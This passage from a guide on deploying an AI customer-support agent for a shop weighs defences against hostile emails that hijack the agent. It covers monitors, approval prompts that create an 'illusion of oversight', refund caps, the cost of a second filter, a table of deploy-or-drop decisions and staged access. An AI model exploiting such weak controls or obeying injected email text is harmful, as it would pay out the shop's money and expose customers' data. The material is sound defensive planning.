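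Layers of defence can also make people careless. The Forum warns that approval prompts which users click through may create an "illusion of oversight". If the shop's manager raised the refund limit to $500 because a monitor was in place, the shop could be worse off than with a $100 limit and no monitor.

The objection is strongest against layers that read hostile text or hold keys, such as an extra model or a proxy. It has little force against removing a tool or having the payment company enforce a cap, since neither adds much that can break. The shop should take those two steps first, then add other defences only if their benefits outweigh their drawbacks.

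Take a second email filter that costs $200 a month and halves the share of hostile emails that hijack the agent, from 2% to 1%. If the layers fail independently, harm falls from 0.1% of hostile emails to 0.05%. With 20 hostile emails a month and a loss of $1,500 each time one succeeds, the filter saves

20 × 0.0005 × $1,500 = $15 a month.

It would need about 270 hostile emails a month to pay for itself, and more if it also flagged honest mail. The same calculation would mislead if applied to the refund caps, because without them a single successful attack could cost far more than $1,500.

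### Dropping a layer, narrowing the task or not deploying

The test results can settle many of these decisions:

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Switching off a control changes no test result, and it guards against no other known failure | Drop the control |
| Nobody has time to update a control or answer its alarms | Find someone to run it, or drop it and judge the agent without it |
| One tool accounts for most of the possible loss | Narrow the tool or give that work to staff |
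| Permitted actions alone can exceed the shop's limit | Lower the caps, or let the agent only propose refunds |
| One failure can exceed the limit and no other control stops it | Do not deploy until a repeat test passes |
| Nobody can stop the agent and revoke its credentials at night | Run it only during working hours, unless it stops automatically |
| The defences take more work than the agent saves | Do not deploy |

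The last of these depends on how many emails the shop receives. If the agent saves two minutes an email, a shop with 10,000 emails a month saves about 333 hours, which easily justifies 20 hours of upkeep. A shop with 300 emails a month would save only ten hours and need the same 20 hours of upkeep. It would do better with a web form on which customers choose an order and attach a photograph. The allied agencies likewise advise organisations to consider alternatives to an agent, including getting rid of low-value processes.

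They also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that rules out the support agent, which handles customers' addresses and pays out money. A shop that accepts the risk can follow their advice to expand an agent's access in stages. For the first month, the agent could draft replies and propose refunds, with staff carrying them out. It could then pay refunds of up to $25 by itself, and later up to $75. Before each increase, the shop should repeat the tests with the new limit and check how often staff had corrected the agent's proposals. If a test fails or an unexplained refund appears, the agent should go back to drafting.
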